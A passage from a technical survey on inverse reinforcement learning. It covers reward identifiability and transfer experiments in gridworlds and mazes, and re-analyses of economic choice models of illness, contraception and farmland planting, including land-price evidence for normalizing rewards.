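Restricting the reward can determine the potential, and so can demonstrations from a second environment, as Section 4 described. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the second method on a grid of 36 cells with four moves and a wind that sometimes pushes the agent one cell further. One demonstrator faced a north wind and the other an east wind of the same strength. The reward could take any value for each of the 144 combinations of cell and move, so any success cannot be explained by restricting the reward to depend only on the state.

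They then retrained the agent in two new settings. In one, a south wind always blew. In the other, there was no wind, but each command moved the agent a quarter turn clockwise from its original direction, so the "up" command moved it right. They measured how far the retrained policy fell short of the best soft value under the true reward. This shortfall is a true value difference, though it includes the entropy bonus.

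The shortfall shrank as the wind in the demonstrations grew stronger, because strong winds from different directions make the two environments less alike. The effect was larger for the turned commands. With a wind that blew only 1% of the time, the recovered reward depended heavily on the random numbers the algorithm started from. Even in favourable conditions, the method needed a lot of data. The largest experiments used a million trajectories of 100 steps from each demonstrator to estimate those 144 numbers.

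Villin and colleagues compare learning a reward from several environments with learning it from one. In each of 20 runs, they generated ten training environments with 20 states and five actions, collected 100 demonstrations, and tested the learned rewards in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the largest shortfall in true soft value across the new environments, multiplied by 100. In the "equally different" sets, a reward learned in any one training environment transfers poorly to each of the others. In the "mixed" sets, some pairs of environments are much more alike than others.

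| What the method learned from | Equally different | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, environments chosen actively from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Reward, chosen actively after a warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Reward, each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward, one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Cloned policy, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

A reward learned in one environment did worse than copying the demonstrator's behaviour from one environment. The method has to choose a potential without evidence, and an agent that replans using the wrong one can end up further from the best policy than an agent that doesn't replan. The last row also shows how r0 would have transferred, since a soft-optimal agent trained on r0 at the demonstrator's temperature reproduces the cloned policy.

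When all ten training environments were equivalent, every method, including cloning, did about equally well on them. A cloned policy is therefore a useful control in any transfer experiment. If it does as well as the retrained policy, the change in dynamics was too mild to test the reward.

In a second experiment, the agent had to find one of three goals in mazes with 49 positions. The method actively chose among 100 mazes and needed 20 demonstrations to match the performance that going through the mazes in turn reached with 100 demonstrations. It often chose mazes whose goals were all walled off. In an open maze of this kind, a soft-optimal demonstrator moves at random, which shows that the reachable positions are all equally good. This demonstration rules out many potentials, although it is useless for imitation.

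### Physical robots and unknown dynamics

The gridworld and maze experiments assume that the researchers know the transition laws exactly. On a physical robot, researchers have to estimate them, often from the demonstrations themselves, which contain few examples of bad moves. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, point out that errors in the estimated dynamics distort the inferred reward. If a risky shortcut is safe in the estimated model, for example, a demonstrator who avoids it appears to dislike the shortcut itself.

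Their method estimates the reward and the dynamics together, and allows the demonstrator's beliefs about the dynamics to be wrong. They report more accurate estimates of both from the same amount of data, including on a transfer task. The method relies on a reward built from known features. Without this restriction, for any dynamics, some reward would explain the choices, so the choices would contain no information about how the robot moves. Errors in the dynamics do not affect the log policy (Section 3).

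Scherer and colleagues trained and tested their arm with the same tool, track and cube, so they didn't test whether it would succeed with a heavier cube or a different gripper. Villin and colleagues note that a robotics laboratory can easily change the mass or friction of objects, while collecting each human demonstration takes much more effort. Researchers in such a laboratory could also make the missing comparison between policies. They would choose two policies in advance, compute their value difference under the learned reward, and run both on the robot before and after the change, measuring the true reward independently.

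## Studies of recorded human decisions

The true reward of a patient, a couple or a farmer cannot be observed, so researchers who study recorded choices cannot check their estimates against it, as they could in a simulation. They can test which conclusions hold when the assumptions change, and occasionally they can also use evidence from outside the choices, such as the price of land. Two research groups have used these methods to re-examine older economic models of employees who fall ill, couples who choose contraception, and American landowners who decide whether to plant crops.

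### Three days without a doctor

In 1998 the economist Donna Gilleskie published a model of what employed people do on each day of a short illness. Van der Laan and colleagues rebuild her data from the 1987 National Medical Expenditure Survey. Their sample has 731 illnesses, one per man, covering 5,356 days. The illnesses are all infectious, parasitic or respiratory conditions that lasted at most 21 days. Each day, the man either works or stays at home, and either sees a doctor or does not, which gives four possible actions. The state includes the day of the illness, the type of diagnosis, the visits and absences so far, sick leave, insurance, income and earlier health.

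Gilleskie asked what would happen if nobody could see a doctor during the first three days. This ban removes two of the four actions on those days. The pseudo-reward is enough to predict how soft-optimal people respond to losing an action (Section 2). Van der Laan and colleagues keep Gilleskie's choice model but replace her formula for utility with flexible estimates, using the debiased estimator from Section 5. They do the same for a model of contraception, discussed below. The table shows the effect of each ban, with 95% intervals in brackets.

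| Effect of the ban | γ = 0.90 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early doctor's visits: value difference | 0.383 (0.310 to 0.455) | 0.379 (0.285 to 0.473) | 0.409 (0.285 to 0.533) |
| No early doctor's visits: discounted visits | −0.225 (−0.251 to −0.198) | −0.225 (−0.253 to −0.197) | −0.232 (−0.263 to −0.200) |
| No sterilization: value difference | 0.352 (0.307 to 0.396) | 0.385 (0.331 to 0.440) | 0.441 (0.370 to 0.513) |
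| No sterilization: discounted births | −0.006 (−0.018 to 0.006) | −0.004 (−0.019 to 0.011) | −0.007 (−0.026 to 0.012) |

The ban lowers the number of visits by a little over a fifth of a visit per illness. Gilleskie also found a large reduction. At γ = 0.99, where later visits count nearly in full, the reduction is 0.232. It would almost disappear if men only postponed their visits to the fourth day, so the model predicts that many men would never make the visit.

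That prediction may be too strong. In the data, a man who reaches the fourth day without a visit has usually chosen not to go, perhaps often because he wasn't very ill. Under the ban, everyone reaches the fourth day without a visit, including men who badly wanted one. The model's state doesn't include the severity of symptoms, and the model treats unrecorded reasons for a visit as shocks independent from day to day. It therefore gives the sicker men the same chance of going on the fourth day as anyone else with the same record.

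### Levels and the choice of zero

The value difference of 0.383 needs no normalization. To estimate the value of each policy separately, van der Laan and colleagues normalize the reward by setting it to zero for working without seeing a doctor, on every day of the illness. With γ = 0.95, the value is then −1.308 for the men's own policy and −0.919 for the policy under the ban. The difference is 0.389, close to the 0.379 in the table. The two figures are equal in theory, but each estimate has its own correction for bias, so they can differ slightly in a finite sample.

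This agreement is a check on the calculations, but it is not evidence for the normalization, because any other choice of zero would give the same difference.

A reward of zero for working while ill is hard to believe, because the analysis also gives zero to every day after recovery. A man who works through his illness is then exactly as well off as a healthy one. Suppose that working while ill is really 1 unit a day worse than being well. For a seven-day illness and γ = 0.95, both policy values would be about 6 units lower, but the effect of the ban would stay the same.

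The −1.308 can be interpreted without the assumption. Under the normalization, the policy of always working and never seeing a doctor has a value of zero, so the men's own policy is worth 1.308 units less. This is an ordinary value difference, and it holds for every reward that fits.

The normalized rewards for single actions are even less robust, because they depend heavily on the assumed discount factor γ. On the first day of illness, the reward for staying at home without a visit, compared with working, is −0.41 if γ = 0, 0.18 if γ = 0.90 and 0.86 if γ = 0.99. An analyst could therefore conclude from the same choices that men dislike staying at home or that they like it, depending on γ. Over the same range of γ, the value difference from the ban stays positive, rising from 0.213 to 0.409.

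### Couples without sterilization

The second model comes from Hotz and Miller's 1993 paper, which introduced their method of inferring value differences from choice frequencies (Section 1). Each year, a couple chooses no contraception, temporary contraception, or sterilization. After sterilization, the couple has no more choices to make. Van der Laan and colleagues link the 1970 and 1975 National Fertility Surveys, which gives them 2,104 couples and 10,441 couple-years, and then remove sterilization from the options.

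The change in births is close to zero. With γ = 0.90, the interval rules out an increase of more than 0.006 births per couple. Van der Laan and colleagues' explanation is that couples who would have chosen sterilization mostly switch to temporary contraception. The choice model builds in much of this pattern, because in a single decision the remaining options keep their old proportions (Section 2), and these couples used temporary contraception about four times as often as no contraception.

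All the estimates for births are slightly negative, although a ban on sterilization would be expected to increase births. With γ = 0.5, the interval barely excludes zero. The coding of the data may explain the negative estimates. A year with an operation counts as a sterilization year even if the couple also had a child that year, so if couples often chose the operation soon after a birth, sterilization would appear to go together with births.

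The survey also ends in 1975, while the couples were still making choices. The analysis gives them a pseudo-reward of zero from then on. By the formula for shortened rollouts in Section 3, the value difference then covers average reward up to 1975 plus the soft value of the situation each couple has reached by then. In effect, it describes a ban that lasts about five years, after which sterilization becomes available again. A permanent ban could have a larger effect on births, because temporary methods would have many more years in which to fail.

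The prediction for those five years has the same weakness as the one for doctor's visits. Couples who chose sterilization left the record, so the analysis has to infer their later behaviour from couples who did not choose it but had the same ages, education, children and previous contraception. Van der Laan and colleagues note that the result relies on this inference. Couples who had firmly decided against more children might use temporary methods more carefully than the couples used to predict their behaviour.

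As the assumed γ rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the value difference grows by 25% for sterilization but only 7% for doctor's visits. The ban on visits lasts three days and γ applies to each day, so the third day still has a weight of 0.81 when γ = 0.90. The ban on sterilization lasts the whole record, and the weight on its fifth year rises from 0.66 to 0.96. The sign of the value difference is the same for every γ tried.

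### Why both bans appear to help

In the table, "value" means average reward, which leaves out the choice shocks. The higher values without access to a doctor or to sterilization therefore do not by themselves show that people would gain from losing that access.

Setting γ to zero restricts the comparison to the first day of illness. The ban then reduces visits by 0.121, so about 12% of men would otherwise see a doctor that day. If every man had the same 12% chance of a visit, soft value, which includes the shocks, would fall from zero to log(1 − 0.121) = −0.129. Differences between the men make the average loss larger. The same data and model therefore imply that the ban raises average reward by 0.213 but lowers average soft value by at least 0.129.

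Removing a rare option produced the same split in the one-state calculation in Section 2. Couples chose sterilization in 7.4% of couple-years, and the log of 0.074 is −2.6. Average reward includes this −2.6 but not the average shock of +2.6 that offsets it when a couple chooses sterilization. A positive value difference therefore mostly reflects how rarely people used the option.

The better measure depends on whether the shocks are real benefits or slips (Section 2). In decisions about medical care and sterilization, the shocks seem much more likely to reflect real but unrecorded reasons, such as a frightening symptom, than slips. Reporting the change in soft value next to the change in average reward would make the table harder to misread.

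### Land prices as outside evidence

The farmland study tests a normalization against evidence other than the owners' choices. In 2013 Paul Scott modelled landowners who decide each year whether to plant crops. Their payoff has a part that depends on crop returns and a fixed part that depends on how long the field has been out of crops. Choices do not identify the fixed part, so Scott normalized it by setting it to zero whenever the owner does not plant. Kalouptsidi and colleagues, including Scott, replace these zeros with information from land sales.

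The reasoning starts from the log identity. If V(s) is the owner's soft value for a field in state s, then, up to a constant, the reward for planting is

r(s, plant) = log π0(plant|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')].

If many buyers compete for farms, a field should sell for about what it is worth to its owner, so the sale price measures V in dollars. The analyst can then calculate the reward for planting and infer the reward for not planting from the choices.

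The study also has to convert dollars into units of choice noise, using how strongly planting responds to expected crop returns. One unit is worth about $734 per acre, with a 95% interval from $358 to $1,110. This is more than three times the average annual crop return of $228, so reasons outside the model strongly influence what owners do.

In *Supplement to “Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models”*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) estimate choice probabilities from land-cover records of 848,384 fields. Of 91,198 farm sales between 2008 and 2013, they keep 24,643, excluding sales of land with buildings, sales within families and sales at extreme prices, among others. They then predict the price per acre from a field's crop history, slope, altitude, soil, county and distance from a city. They assume a discount factor of 0.95.

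The table shows the fixed part of the payoff under both approaches, averaged over fields, in dollars per acre.

| Decision and history of the field | Scott's zeros | Land prices |
|---|---|---|
| Plant, after crops last year | −722 | −1,229 |
| Plant, after one year without crops | −2,584 | −1,119 |
| Plant, after two or more years without crops | −5,071 | −4,530 |
| Do not plant, after crops last year | 0 | −2,380 |
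| Do not plant, after one year without crops | 0 | 470 |
| Do not plant, after two or more years without crops | 0 | −455 |

Kalouptsidi and colleagues test and reject the hypothesis that the three payoffs for not planting are all zero. The estimates based on land prices are also more plausible. Leaving a field fallow for a year lets the soil recover, so planting should then cost less. The estimated cost of planting after a fallow year falls from $1,229 to $1,119 when land prices are used, but more than triples when the payoffs for not planting are assumed to be zero.

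The two columns differ by potential shaping. Subtracting one from the other gives a potential of about −$10,140 for fields in crops last year, −$8,170 after one year without crops and −$9,090 after two or more. With γ = 0.95, these three numbers reproduce all six differences in the table. They also mean that, under the zeros, an acre would be worth some $8,000 to $10,000 more than under the price-based model, in a sample where the average sale price is $7,940.

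An error in the overall level of the potential would do little harm (Section 4). If buyers paid an extra $2,000 for every acre in the hope of building houses on it one day, all six payoffs would shift by the same $100 a year. The important quantity is how the price of a given kind of field varies with its crop history. The payoff for not planting is −$2,380 after crops and $470 after a year without them, and the 95% intervals for these figures do not overlap, so adjusting the level could not bring both to zero.

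The rejection still depends on the assumption that prices measure owners' values. Kalouptsidi and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that there are many small owners and no evidence that land use changes when a field is sold. They consider the sold fields similar to American fields in general, although the sold fields are closer to cities and lower on average, at 371 metres instead of 688. An unrecorded difference in quality would be a more serious problem. If fields with a long history of crops have better soil than the soil categories show, the analysis would attribute the higher price to the crop history.

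### One elasticity, two effects of a tax

Kalouptsidi and colleagues use both sets of payoffs to predict how owners would respond to two changes. The first is a lasting 10% rise in crop returns. Both sets give a long-run elasticity of 0.57, so the area under crops grows by about 5.7%. The two predictions must agree because this change adds a known amount to the reward, and its effect does not depend on the potential.

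The second change raises the cost of planting crops two years in a row, much as a tax on fertilizer would. The increase is 10% of the amount by which a fallow year makes planting cheaper. (The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, but the reported results fit this description.) With land prices, a fallow year makes planting cheaper by an average of $110 per acre, so the change is a tax of $11, and cropland shrinks by 16% in the long run. With Scott's zeros, a fallow year appears to make planting $1,862 more expensive, so the change becomes a payment of $186, and cropland grows by 32%.

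These dollar amounts are averages over all fields, only about 15% of which are in crops, so they explain the direction of the two responses better than their size. The change fails the condition of Kalouptsidi and colleagues from Section 3, so an analyst could have known without sale prices that the prediction would depend on the zeros.

### Testing responses and testing levels

A predicted response can be checked against behaviour. If an insurer stopped paying for visits in the first three days of an illness, an analyst could compare the actual fall in visits with the predicted 0.23, allowing for the loss of insurance cover being milder than a ban. If crop returns stayed 10% higher for many years, the area under crops should grow by about 5.7%. Neither study includes such a test. The agreement between Gilleskie's result and the new estimate is weaker evidence, because both come from the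 same survey and the same choice model.

If such a prediction failed, the choice model, the discount factor, or the list of state variables could be wrong. A successful prediction would support those assumptions but leave the potential as uncertain as before. Both farmland models would pass the test on crop returns, but one predicts more cropland under the tax and the other predicts less, so a government's introduction of the tax could provide a test between them.

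Without such an intervention, testing a level requires measuring what people receive or would pay. In another example, from shipping, Kalouptsidi used the prices of new ships and of ships sold for demolition to show in 2014 that scrap values vary greatly with market conditions, so setting them to zero would be wrong in that industry.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues use land prices only to calculate the reward for planting, so their two models differ only in ways that behaviour cannot identify. Researchers could also use prices to estimate the reward for not planting, independently of owners' choices. If this estimate disagreed with the one inferred from choices, either the prices would not measure owners' values or the choice model would not fit the owners.

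The surveys of patients and couples contain no comparable price. A useful substitute would be how much more employees would pay for insurance that covers early visits than for otherwise identical insurance that does not. This difference would measure the option's value to them in dollars, including the unrecorded reasons for a visit that average reward leaves out.
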